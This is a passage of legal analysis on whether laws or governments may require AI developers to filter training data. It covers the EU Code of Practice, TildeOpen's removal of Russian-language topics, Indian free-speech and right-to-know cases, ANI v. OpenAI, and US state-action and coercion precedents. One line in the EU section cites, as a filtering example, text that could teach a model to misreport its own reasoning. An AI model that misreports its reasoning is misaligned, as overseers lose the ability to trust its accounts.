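The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions the filtering of training data, and most of the leading developers have signed it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

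That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to "appropriate" safety mitigations. Its list of examples begins with filtering and cleaning training data, and also includes monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting who may use it. The chapter illustrates data filtering with text that might teach a model bad habits, such as misreporting its own reasoning, not with text about weapons. The Code's recitals encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

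It is hard to call this an order to filter, because a company can sign the Code and use output controls instead, or decline to sign and prove compliance another way. A company that still chooses to filter appears to do so voluntarily.

The counterargument is that the choice is less free than it appears. The duty to reduce systemic risk is binding law, and the Commission says that signing the Code of Practice brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can enforce the rules by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard. A company might also worry about being judged badly after an accident if it had ignored the first item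 on an official list of examples.

This pressure is greatest on developers of open-weight models. The Code requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals and run it without an output monitor, so if the model is highly capable, filtering its pretraining data may be one of the few measures left apart from withholding the weights. Such a developer could plausibly argue that EU law had made it filter, particularly if it had a letter from the Commission rejecting its other safeguards. Without such a letter, a court would probably conclude that the law imposed a general duty to make products safe and that the company chose how to meet it.

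The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody can sue it in the European Court of Human Rights. A claimant would instead rely on Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights before the EU courts or a national court. Article 11(1) protects the receipt of information in nearly the same words as Article 10 of the Convention, and EU courts interpret it in line with Article 10.

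### TildeOpen and the Russian-language web

Bioweapons filters remove subjects that few people need to read about. TildeOpen's makers removed something more political, and they did it with public money.

Bergmanis and colleagues were worried about propaganda. They cite research on the Pravda network, a group of websites that published more than 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. In an audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. To filter out propaganda, the team first blacklisted web domains known for disinformation, including those that the EU has sanctioned or Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they shared, then deleted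 the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

This second step removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. The corpus has 77.5 billion distinct tokens of Russian, so if the deleted documents were of average length, they contained roughly four billion tokens, about two fifths as many as the Latvian part of the corpus.

The team treats Russian differently out of concern for pluralism. Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine face up to 15 years in prison, and the law also suppresses favourable writing about LGBT people. Russian pages on these subjects lean towards the state's view because the state has suppressed other views. The other languages in the corpus come from places where people can disagree in public.

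That is a serious argument, but the filter does not fit it well because it sorts documents by topic, not by opinion. A Russian exile's essay against the war shares much of its vocabulary with a state broadcaster's defence of it, so deleting their topic group removes both. The corpus may therefore lose the few dissenting voices that survived Russian censorship. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances from sources such as forums. They did not train a comparison model without the filter because it would have cost too much, and they have not tested the model for political bias. Nobody knows, then, whether the filter made the model's answers about Russia more balanced or just less informed.

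The two steps are also legally different. The team describes compliance with the official restrictions as a legal obligation and "not a research decision or an editorial choice". If that is right, the law requires part of the blacklist, even though people could otherwise lawfully read and keep the text it removes. But the team may be wrong, because the EU measures prohibit broadcasting and distributing the sanctioned outlets' content, and no court appears to have decided whether copying an article into a training corpus counts as either. The topic filter was the team's own idea, and no law required the team to delete Russian pages about history.

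Public funding does not obviously change that. The project received EU research money, computing time on the LUMI supercomputer from a European public body, and support from Latvia's recovery plan. According to the acknowledgements, the views are the authors' own, and nothing in the paper suggests that a funder asked for the topic filter. In 2003 the Strasbourg court treated Radio France as a non-governmental organisation, although it depended heavily on state money, because the law guaranteed its editorial independence. That case concerned whether the broadcaster could bring a complaint, but the reasoning suggests that funding a model is not the same as controlling it. The situation would be different if a grant condition had required the topic filter.

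If a claimant got past these obstacles, the state's best precedent would be *RT France v. Council* (2022), which Bergmanis and colleagues cite in support of the official bans. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had banned the Russian state channel RT from broadcasting in the EU a few days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and RT's French arm sued. The EU's General Court agreed that the ban restricted freedom of expression but upheld it because it had a legal basis, aimed to protect public order and security from a propaganda campaign, and was temporary and reversible. RT France could still carry out research and interviews. The judges briefly added that if stopping the broadcasts was justified, so was stopping the public from receiving them.

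The ruling would help defend the blacklist, at least for the sanctioned outlets, but it gives much less support to anything like the topic filter. The filter removed writers because of their subjects, whereas the ban named particular broadcasters under state control. The ban also had an end date that the Council had to revisit. The gaps that filtering leaves in a model last until someone trains it further. A state that ordered such a filter would have to explain why keeping out RT required removing independent Russian historians too.

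## India's right to know and its reach over private companies

India's Supreme Court has taken the right to receive information further than American or European courts. It has made election candidates and a bank reveal facts that voters need, and in 2023 it held that people can enforce freedom of expression against private parties as well as the state. An Indian user therefore has an argument, though a weak one, against a developer that chooses to filter. The older Indian cases are much more useful against a government that orders filtering.

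### From secret documents to election finance

The right to know first appeared in *State of Uttar Pradesh v. Raj Narain* (1975). Raj Narain was challenging his loss to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in a parliamentary election. He wanted to see a government manual on protecting the prime minister when she travelled, but officials said it was secret. Justice Mathew wrote that the people have a right to know every public act of their officials, and that this right derives from freedom of speech. But he wrote only a concurring opinion, and the Court set aside an order to disclose the manual and told the High Court to reconsider the claim of secrecy.

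In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), the Court did order the disclosure of letters between the law minister and two chief justices about whether to keep a Delhi judge in office. Justice Bhagwati reasoned that open government follows from the right to know, so secrecy must be the exception. Neither case gives much support to a user of a filtered model, because both concerned papers the state itself was withholding.

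In *Cricket Association of Bengal* (1995), the association had sold the television rights to an international tournament to a foreign company. The state broadcaster and its ministry claimed a monopoly over broadcasting and obstructed the company. The Court said that free expression includes the viewers' right to be informed and entertained, and told the government to set up an independent authority for the airwaves. Justice Jeevan Reddy added that viewers' rights matter more than the broadcaster's, and that a private monopoly threatens them as much as a public one. An AI user could quote that passage if a few companies came to supply nearly all models. But Jeevan Reddy was discussing airwaves, which, unlike a company's servers, are scarce and belong to the public.

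In *Union of India v. Association for Democratic Reforms* (2002), the Court applied the right to know to information about private people. It directed the Election Commission to make candidates declare their criminal records, assets and education. Parliament passed a law to shorten the list, and the Court struck it down in 2003. In February 2024, in another case brought by the Association, five judges struck down the electoral bonds scheme, which let companies and individuals give money to political parties anonymously. They ordered the State Bank of India, which had sold the bonds, to hand over its records for publication. Chief Justice Chandrachud explained that the right now extends beyond the affairs of the state to whatever information people need to take part in democracy.

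No American decision goes that far. But the Indian Court was dealing with existing facts that someone could hand over, and it acted through a public body each time. The link to democracy also limits what a user could claim. Voters can choose between parties without knowing how to make a virus more transmissible. They would have a stronger complaint if a model's corpus left out reporting on communal riots or election fraud.

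### Pages and newsprint

The closest Indian precedents for a rule about training data concern limits on how much newspapers could print. In *Sakal Papers v. Union of India* (1961), the Pune company that published *Sakal*, a Marathi daily, challenged a law that let the government fix how many pages a newspaper could sell at a given price. *Sakal* would have had to either raise its price and lose readers or keep its price and cut pages. The government defended the law as a business regulation that protected small papers from large ones. The Supreme Court struck it down because either choice would reduce the spread of news.

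*Bennett Coleman v. Union of India* (1972) arose from a shortage of newsprint. The government rationed imports and capped the larger dailies at ten pages, even if they were willing to print fewer copies to save paper. By four votes to one, the Court accepted the rationing but struck down the cap. The majority said that press freedom lies in the "volume of news and views" as well as in circulation. It also held that the government could not avoid Article 19 by calling its policy an import control, because the test was the policy's direct effect on newspapers.

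A state that ordered developers to filter their data would probably say that it was regulating a manufacturing process. *Bennett Coleman* is a good answer, and a better one than the American comparison with a tax or ban on ink, because the Indian court actually ruled on controls over an input, newsprint. A filtering mandate also looks worse than the page limits in one respect, because it would pick out documents by subject, whereas the limits applied whatever a newspaper printed.

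The analogy has two weak points. Everyone agrees that a newspaper is expression, but no Indian court appears to have decided whether a language model's output is. The page limits also shrank the whole newspaper, whereas a filter that removes weapons research leaves nearly everything else in the model.

Companies can also use *Bennett Coleman* to get around the rule that only citizens have Article 19 rights. The Court let shareholders and editors sue because they exercised their own freedom of speech through their newspapers. The Indian founders of an Indian AI company could make the same argument against a mandate.

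Justice Mathew, who wrote about the right to know three years later, was the only dissenter. He thought that free speech exists largely so that the public can hear a range of voices, and that spreading scarce newsprint among more papers could serve this purpose. His reasoning is not binding because it comes from a dissent, but it would support a government that wanted developers to add text in neglected Indian languages, or one that defended a filter as good for the audience.

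### Finding a permitted reason

The state may restrict speech only for the reasons in Article 19(2), and the Supreme Court of India has treated that list as closed. In *Sakal Papers*, it held that the government could not restrict speech in the general public interest, a ground the Constitution accepts for restricting business but not speech. In the electoral bonds case, it held that fighting untaxed money was not on the list either. All five judges in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh and Others* (2023) agreed that courts cannot add new grounds.

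Article 19(2)'s list of grounds for restricting speech omits public safety, which makes safety filtering harder to justify in India than in Europe. In *Romesh Thappar v. State of Madras* (1950), the Court struck down a ban on a left-wing weekly because the law behind it served "public safety", a phrase broad enough to include public health. When Parliament amended Article 19(2) the next year, it added public order but not safety or health.

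A government would therefore have to fit each filter under a ground that the drafters wrote for something else:

| Subject removed from the corpus | Most plausible ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Making biological or chemical weapons | Security of the state, or public order | A research paper is several steps away from an attack |
| Breaking into power grids | Security of the state | Defenders learn from the same papers |
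| Dangerous medical advice | None fits well | Health is not on the list |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Decency or morality | Very little, since possessing it is already a crime |
| Arguments for secession | Sovereignty and integrity of India | Advocacy is protected until it becomes incitement |

The difficulty in the first row comes from a 1960 case about Ram Manohar Lohia, a socialist leader prosecuted for urging farmers not to pay higher irrigation charges. The Court required a close link between the speech and public disorder, and found the link in his case far-fetched. A virology paper may be even further from any disorder, since most of its readers are virologists. The state would reply that Lohia could cause trouble only by persuading many people, while a single capable reader could use a recipe for a nerve agent. This distinction is sensible, and a court facing a credible threat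 of mass death would probably accept it. The ground of incitement to an offence fits less well, because a methods section does not urge anyone to do anything.

### Vague laws and unpublished orders

A law that restricts speech on a permitted ground must also be clear about what it prohibits. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to send online messages that were "grossly offensive" or caused "annoyance". People could not tell in advance what those words covered, so they would avoid lawful speech too. A statute requiring developers to remove "harmful" text would have the same defect, though one that listed specific pathogens and techniques would be more likely to be upheld.

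The Court also narrowed the rule that made websites remove unlawful material on request, so they now have to act only on a court order or an official notice. It reasoned that a private company should not have to decide which of millions of complaints are valid. A filtering mandate would give companies that task, and they would pass it to a classifier. The Court upheld the government's separate power to block websites, however, because that power was tied to grounds in Article 19(2) and officials had to record their reasons.

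*Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020) concerned the communications blackout the government imposed on Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish her Srinagar edition. The Court held that Article 19 protects speech over the internet and that a shutdown must be proportionate. It must actually serve a permitted aim, be the least restrictive measure that would work, and do no more harm than the aim justifies. The Court also told the government to publish its shutdown orders so that people could challenge them, and ruled that it could not suspend the internet indefinitely. The Court left officials to review their own orders and did not itself restore the connection.

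The duty to publish would matter most for filtering done under government pressure. If a ministry sent developers a confidential list of subjects to avoid, the secrecy alone would be a strong reason to set the request aside, if the request came to light. The rule against indefinite restrictions is harder to apply, because developers cannot lift a pretraining filter after a week. A court might ask for a fresh review before each training run.

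### Suing a private company

*Kaushal Kishor* sets India apart. In 2016 a minister in Uttar Pradesh dismissed a gang-rape allegation as political, and the litigation that followed led the Supreme Court to consider, among other general questions, whether the right to free expression binds private people. According to JURIST's *India Supreme Court rules fundamental rights enforceable against private parties* (2023), four of the five judges held that Article 19, which protects free expression, and Article 21, which protects life and liberty, apply even against private individuals and entities.

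The majority drew on foreign rulings and on earlier Indian cases about matters such as pollution. But in many of those cases the court had ordered the state to control a private wrongdoer, which is a more modest step than enforcing a right directly against the wrongdoer. The majority did not say which private parties owe the duty or what a claimant must prove. It also did not enforce the right against anyone, because it answered the questions and sent the case to another bench.

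Agarwal's (2025) *Case Summary* lists Justice Nagarathna as dissenting. She agreed that the listed grounds for restricting speech are exhaustive, but disagreed that Article 19 binds private people. In her view, they should answer for their conduct under ordinary law, with a narrow exception for unlawful detention. The text of the Constitution supports her, because it is explicit where it binds private parties, as in its bans on untouchability and forced labour. Article 19(2) lets "the State" restrict speech by making a law, which a company cannot do. If Article 19(1)(a) applied to companies as it stands, a newspaper would have no lawful justification for rejecting an article, so judges would have to invent justifications for private parties. Law and Other Things' *Restricting Free Speech* argues that the judgment added to the confusion.

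Later courts have made little use of this part of the ruling. They cite *Kaushal Kishor* more often for the closed list of grounds, and no reported decision appears to have relied on it to make a company supply information. In October 2025, a user whose account WhatsApp had blocked petitioned the Supreme Court. The judges asked what fundamental right anyone has to use WhatsApp, doubted that a constitutional petition could be brought against a company that is not the state, and let the user withdraw the petition. The judges' remarks at the hearing are not a holding, but they suggest how a similar complaint about a chatbot would go.

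*Article 19(1)(a), Third Party Apps, and the "Right to Truth"*, an academic paper, would extend the ruling to platforms that remove lawful posts because they are overcautious about complying with the law. A developer that filters out too much training data for fear of liability is in a similar position. But the users in the paper want to speak on a platform that is open to everyone else, while the user of a filtered model wants the developer to train it on the missing material so that it can explain that material.

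Suppose an Indian toxicologist sues a developer because filtering left its model unable to answer questions about nerve agents. She would have to show that *Kaushal Kishor* applies to the company and that the right to know includes this model's summary of papers she can read elsewhere. She would also have to overcome the developer's interest in choosing its own material, and then ask a judge to order a new training run. A court could reject her claim at any of these points, and it would probably do so at one of them.

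She might do better to sue the government for failing to regulate developers. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), the Supreme Court found no law against sexual harassment at work, so it wrote rules that bound public and private employers until Parliament legislated. Indian judges are willing to fill a gap in the law when they consider it serious enough. But harassment threatened women's safety and their ability to work at all, which is a much greater harm than a chatbot lacking some knowledge of chemistry.

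### Foreign developers have no Article 19 rights

Most leading AI developers are American, and an Indian ruling from September 2025 would keep them from invoking free speech against an order to filter training data. X Corp, which runs the social network X, challenged Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, the court upheld the portal and held that foreign companies cannot claim Article 19 rights.

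X had tried to get around this through Article 14, which guarantees equality to foreigners too. Court Book's *Karnataka High Court Dismisses X Corp Plea Against Takedown Orders* quotes Justice Nagaprasanna's reply that a foreign company cannot use Article 14 to raise what is really an Article 19 claim. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak and notes that the Calcutta High Court has let companies incorporated abroad bring constitutional petitions. In a statement printed by The Wire (2025), X said that the ruling conflicted with a recent Bombay High Court decision and that its users' voice was at the heart of its platform. X has appealed to a larger bench, and South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition* reports its claim to have received 29,118 requests in the first half of 2025.

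If the ruling stands, a free speech claim against a filtering order in India would fall to citizens who use the models, though OpenAI or Google could still argue that the order had no basis in statute. In the United States, by contrast, the developer is best placed to challenge a mandate, and users have trouble getting into court. Indian users would also have to rely on Indian precedent. Bose (2025) reports in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* that the judge warned against importing American free speech law, so the decisions on parades and news feeds that help developers in the United States may carry little weight.

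### Twenty-five books

India recently applied one of the grounds in the table to books. On August 5, 2025, the Home Department of Jammu and Kashmir declared 25 books forfeit to the government, saying they spread false narratives and encouraged secession. The list included Arundhati Roy's *Azadi*, a history of the Kashmir dispute by the lawyer A.G. Noorani, and a book by Anuradha Bhasin, who brought the case about the internet shutdown. The criminal procedure code lets police seize copies of forfeited books wherever they find them.

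The code also requires the government to state its grounds and lets anyone with an interest in a book ask three High Court judges to set the order aside. Readers have succeeded this way before. A lawyer, a filmmaker and an activist challenged Maharashtra's ban on a scholarly book about the seventeenth-century king Shivaji. The High Court quashed the ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2010. In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a direct challenge to the Kashmir order and sent the petitioner to the High Court. Others, including a retired air vice marshal and one of the banned authors, also challenged the order there, but no final decision appears to have followed.

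The order does not mention training data, but a developer in India that holds the text of these books may wonder whether its files count as copies. The cautious choice is to delete them. That would be mandated filtering, or something close to it, and it would remove political history that people need to judge their government. India's closed list of grounds would thus make it easier to defend a filter against separatist history than one against dangerous medical advice.

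### ANI v. OpenAI

The first Indian judgment on training data is about copyright. ANI, a news agency, sued OpenAI in November 2024 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and for reproducing them in answers. In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), decided on July 24, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. He stressed that his findings were provisional and would not affect the final outcome. ANI has appealed, and two judges were due to take it up on September 8, according to Bar and Bench's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*.

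The Copyright Act allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Bansal held that storing articles for training is private, because only the model has access to them, and that training is a form of research. He considered the dealing fair because ChatGPT does not replace a news agency, ANI had shown no loss, and the public benefits. Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* notes that licences might still be needed in other cases. *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, by Bhalla and Singhal, lists several questions that remain for trial, including how much of their training data models memorise.

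Bansal based his ruling on the Copyright Act, not on Article 19(1)(a). He came closest to invoking the Constitution when he wrote that ChatGPT's benefits fit a "broader constitutional and statutory commitment to advancing knowledge and learning", but he didn't name an article. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) points out that two earlier Delhi rulings had interpreted the fair dealing rules in light of Article 19. It says Bansal went further by holding that the rules define users' rights and are not mere exceptions.

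"User" here means whoever uses the copyrighted work, in this case OpenAI, not the person typing into ChatGPT. The right lets a developer put articles into a corpus, but the judgment doesn't require it to. Bansal described safety filtering as an ordinary step in building a model, and nobody in the case objected to it.

The Broadband India Forum, a think tank on OpenAI's side, did argue that an injunction would reduce access to information for developers and the public. Arul George Scaria, a law professor whom the court had appointed to advise it, noted that people use ChatGPT to learn about events. Bansal agreed that AI has changed how people seek information, and counted the harm to millions of Indian users, many of whom do not pay, as a reason to refuse the injunction. A user challenging a government mandate could cite these points, since an order that removed much of a model's knowledge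 would harm the same people. But a judge who weighs the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction does not thereby recognise a right that anyone can enforce.

SpicyIP asks whether the law should require developers to keep a free version or release their weights, if the public benefit depends on people being able to use ChatGPT without paying. Such a law would require developers to supply a model, but not to train it on any particular document.

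The case also includes a small example of a source disappearing from a chatbot. In November 2024, the court heard that OpenAI had put ANI's web domain on a blocklist in October, according to *HC summons OpenAI over ANI's copyright infringement petition* (Kakkar, 2024). OpenAI later blocked the site from ChatGPT's search function as well. *ANI v OpenAI* (Sudheendra, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cannot give users updates with ANI as the only source and displays a notice instead.

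Users may have lost less than this suggests, because the block removes ANI's own pages while much of its reporting may remain on other sites. ANI complained that OpenAI could still copy its reports from the websites of newspapers that subscribe to its service, and Bansal answered that those newspapers could block OpenAI too. The block also differs from a safety filter because ANI did not want OpenAI to use its work without payment, and had offered a licence for $7.5 million. Under the right to receive information, ANI was therefore a speaker unwilling to communicate for free. By contrast, a virologist whose paper is removed by a safety filter has usually published it for anyone to read.

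OpenAI also argued that Indian law does not apply to training on American servers. Bansal provisionally disagreed, because the copying begins with pages fetched from India and the answers appear in India. If courts extended that reasoning to a filtering statute, OpenAI might have to follow Indian rules about a corpus it assembles in the United States. The Karnataka ruling would prevent it from challenging those rules on free speech grounds.

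### Models that the state pays for

India is also paying for models of its own. The government's IndiaAI Mission has given subsidised computing power to Sarvam AI, a private company in Bengaluru that launched its first large models in February 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public university, leads BharatGen, another government-funded project.

Since 2002, the Supreme Court has decided whether a body counts as the state by asking whether the government dominates it financially, functionally and administratively. Cheap computing from the government is unlikely to make Sarvam part of the state. BharatGen is much more likely to qualify because a public institution runs it. If it does, its filtering could raise an Article 19 question without relying on *Kaushal Kishor*.

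The best precedent for such a claim is *Life Insurance Corporation v. Manubhai Shah* (1992). The state-owned insurer's house magazine had published an attack on a consumer advocate's research, and the insurer refused to print his reply. In a companion case, the state broadcaster had refused to show an award-winning documentary about the Bhopal gas disaster. The Court ruled against both, holding that a state outlet that turns a speaker away must justify the refusal under Article 19(2). It did not suggest that the magazine had to print every submission. An American agency in the same position could at least argue that the magazine was government speech.

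Suppose BharatGen's makers left writing that criticised the government's handling of Bhopal out of its training data. An excluded author could rely on this case without having to prove that the model's output is speech. The makers would answer that a corpus is raw material, and that authors don't submit work to it or notice when their work is left out.

A filter that removed weapons research from a public model might first need a statute from Parliament or a state legislature, because Article 19(2) allows restrictions on speech only by law. The Court takes this requirement literally. In 1986 it ordered a school to take back three Jehovah's Witness children who had stood for the national anthem but would not sing it, partly because the rule they had broken was only a departmental circular. If the filter restricts speech at all, a laboratory's internal policy could not justify it, however dangerous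 the documents were.

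## When a company's filtering counts as an act of the state in the United States

An American user's claim fails under the state action requirement if the developer filtered the data on its own initiative. India's Supreme Court has allowed people to enforce free speech rights against private parties, and Europeans can sometimes rely on a state duty to protect those rights, but Americans have neither option. If officials pressured the developer to filter, the user may have a claim against those officials, but it would be very hard to prove.

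### Why size doesn't matter

The leading case is about public-access television. New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City had chosen a private nonprofit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run Manhattan's. FIRE's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* recounts that DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film criticising the network, which broadcast it and later suspended them from all its services. They sued under the First Amendment. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against them because the network was not a state actor.

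A private body can become a state actor if it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, if the government compels it to act, or if the two act jointly. Very few functions meet the first test, mainly running elections and governing a company town. Hosting other people's speech does not meet it, and Techdirt's *Supreme Court Signals Loud And Clear* (2019) quotes the Court's examples of grocery stores with bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights. Collecting text to train a language model is even less like a traditional government function.

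A developer's size would not make its filtering an act of the state. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a government licence, contract, monopoly or extensive regulation does not turn a company into a state actor. It had reached the same result in 1974 for a heavily regulated electricity company with a local monopoly. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to YouTube, rejecting a conservative video producer's argument that the site had grown so large that it was a public forum. A dominant AI developer might have trouble with antitrust law, but its users would still have no First Amendment claim against it.

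*First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the Court took the questions in *Halleck* in the wrong order. The film-makers had argued that running a public forum is a job for government. The Court answered that the channels could not be a public forum unless the network was already a state actor. The four dissenters thought that the city had in effect hired the network to run a forum for it. Their view might help users of a chatbot that a company runs for a city's residents under a contract with the city. It would not help users of ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies created those products for themselves.

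### From persuasion to coercion

Officials may urge a company to filter, and the company may agree, but the First Amendment applies when the urging becomes a threat. The claimant would then sue the official, and doesn't have to show that the company has become part of the state, because the threat is an act of government.

The rule on government pressure comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications that it considered bad for young people. It reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions and told him that the police had the lists too. A police officer then visited him to see what he had done. The distributor stopped circulating the books, and their publishers sued. The commission, which had no power to punish anyone itself, replied that it only gave booksellers advice. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because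 the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats. A developer that officials pressure to filter its training data is in the same position as the distributor, and the people whose documents it filters out are in the same position as the publishers.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously extended this reasoning to insurers. Maria Vullo was New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London after the Parkland school shooting in 2018. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in technical violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The Court had to assume at that stage that the NRA's account was true, and it held that the account described a First Amendment violation.

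The test is whether the official's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" aimed at punishing or suppressing the claimant's speech. The Court endorsed four factors as a guide, none of them decisive:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
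- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

An offer to overlook violations can be just as coercive as a threat to prosecute them.

Vullo argued that she had regulated business relationships, not speech. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument because her alleged aim was to stifle the NRA's advocacy. So an official who forced a developer to filter could not escape liability just by arguing that a training corpus is not speech.

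Justice Jackson's concurrence gives the official a better defence. She noted that governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law, so a claimant must also show that the coercion violated someone's speech rights. That is easy when the official threatens a book distributor, whose business is spreading other people's speech, and harder when the official threatens an insurer. A threat against an AI developer falls somewhere in between, so the claimant would still have to show that filtering a corpus restricts speech. The test also refers to the claimant's own speech, so an author whose paper was filtered out could meet it more easily than a user who wanted to learn from the paper.

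A plaintiff who proves coercion may still not receive damages. When NRA v. Vullo returned to the Second Circuit in 2025, the court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Earlier coercion cases had mostly involved companies that carried speech, while hers involved insurers. An official who had pressured a developer over training data would make the same argument.

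### Who may sue after *Murthy*

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court made such a claim much harder to bring. Two states and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some messages were aggressive. A White House official who wanted Facebook to remove a post wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". The lower courts ordered several agencies to stop coercing or significantly encouraging the platforms. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because no claimant had standing, the personal stake required to sue in federal court.

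Justice Barrett's majority opinion required a claimant to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the claimant's posts on that topic. Because the claimants wanted an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen again and that a court order would prevent it.

Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, came closest. But Facebook had begun limiting her pages before most of its contacts with the officials, and those contacts had largely died down by the time she sued in August 2022. Facebook could also keep enforcing a policy it had adopted under pressure, and then an order against the officials would not help her.

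Users of a filtered model would have more trouble than Hines on each point. She knew which of her posts Facebook had restricted, but users rarely know what a developer has removed. Developers such as OpenAI already filter out weapons research for their own reasons. A court order telling officials to leave a developer alone would leave finished models unchanged, and could affect later training only if the developer then chose to put the documents back.

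The claimants in *Murthy* also argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any social media user sue over anyone's censorship. To sue, a listener needs a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker", as the professors who had invited Ernest Mandel and the patients who bought prescription drugs had. The claimants' argument that they needed social media for their work failed because they could not point to a specific removal that had harmed them.

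EFF, which has long supported the right to receive information, thinks *Murthy* narrows it. Even if Barthold is right that pressure on an AI company burdens the public, a member of the public cannot sue on that basis alone after *Murthy*. A pharmacologist would have a better chance if she had paid for a model to help her study antidotes and found that the next version lacked information about nerve agents. She could rely on her connection to the developer, but only if the developer would have kept the documents about nerve agents without government pressure.

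She might try suing for damages, since Barrett noted that a claimant seeking compensation needs to trace only the past injury. But since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it has been practically impossible to get damages from a federal official for violating the First Amendment. State officials can be sued for damages, though they can plead immunity, as Vullo did.

Justice Alito and two other dissenters thought that Hines had standing and that the White House had plainly coerced Facebook. Alito warned that officials would conclude that a coercive campaign "may get by" if they ran it with enough sophistication. The majority did not decide whether there had been coercion, and it expressed no view on the Fifth Circuit's test, under which significant encouragement without a threat can make a company's decision count as the government's.

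### A suggestion, a threat and an agreement

Suppose the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes a list of techniques for making viruses more transmissible and suggests that AI developers filter papers describing them out of pretraining data. Because the CDC does not regulate AI developers and the suggestion carries no penalty, it counts as persuasion, which the Constitution allows.

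A user could argue that the CDC had significantly encouraged the filter, as the Fifth Circuit found it had encouraged the removal of posts. But the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim in 2023. A California election office had reported a lawyer's post to Twitter, and the court ruled against the lawyer because Twitter had applied its own rules to the post. A developer that reviewed the CDC's list and decided for itself what to remove would be in much the same position as Twitter.

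Suppose a state attorney general writes to a developer that his office will investigate it for consumer fraud unless it trains its next model without any material on abortion pills. He has the power to investigate, he has named the consequence, and any company lawyer would read the letter as a threat. An actual violation of consumer law by the developer would not change this, because the insurers in *Vullo* had admitted violations too. Such pressure is at least as likely to come from a state as from the federal government. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) describe a patchwork of state AI rules that grew because Congress has passed no comprehensive law.

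The developer, or a publisher whose pages the developer removed, would have a strong case over the attorney general's letter. A user's case would be weaker, partly because the developer might respond by training the model to refuse questions about abortion pills, which is cheaper than filtering the data. The threat would still be unconstitutional, but the user would then be complaining about refusals rather than filtering.

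The third example is a voluntary safety agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let a federal institute test their models before release. A later agreement might also commit a developer to filter weapons research out of its training data. A company that signs freely has not been coerced, so a user would have to argue that the government and the company had acted jointly.

If a developer filtered its data under a voluntary agreement with a government agency, whether the filtering counted as state action would depend on who made the decisions. If the developer chose the classifier and set the threshold, the filtering would be its own act. If agency staff picked the documents and had to approve the threshold, the arrangement would be closer to the "active, meaningful control" that the Fifth Circuit looked for. And if the agency had hinted that it would inspect companies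 more often if they refused to sign, *Vullo* would apply even though everyone called the agreement voluntary.

### The government as a customer

Officials can also get what they want by writing it into a contract. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order applies only to federal purchases.

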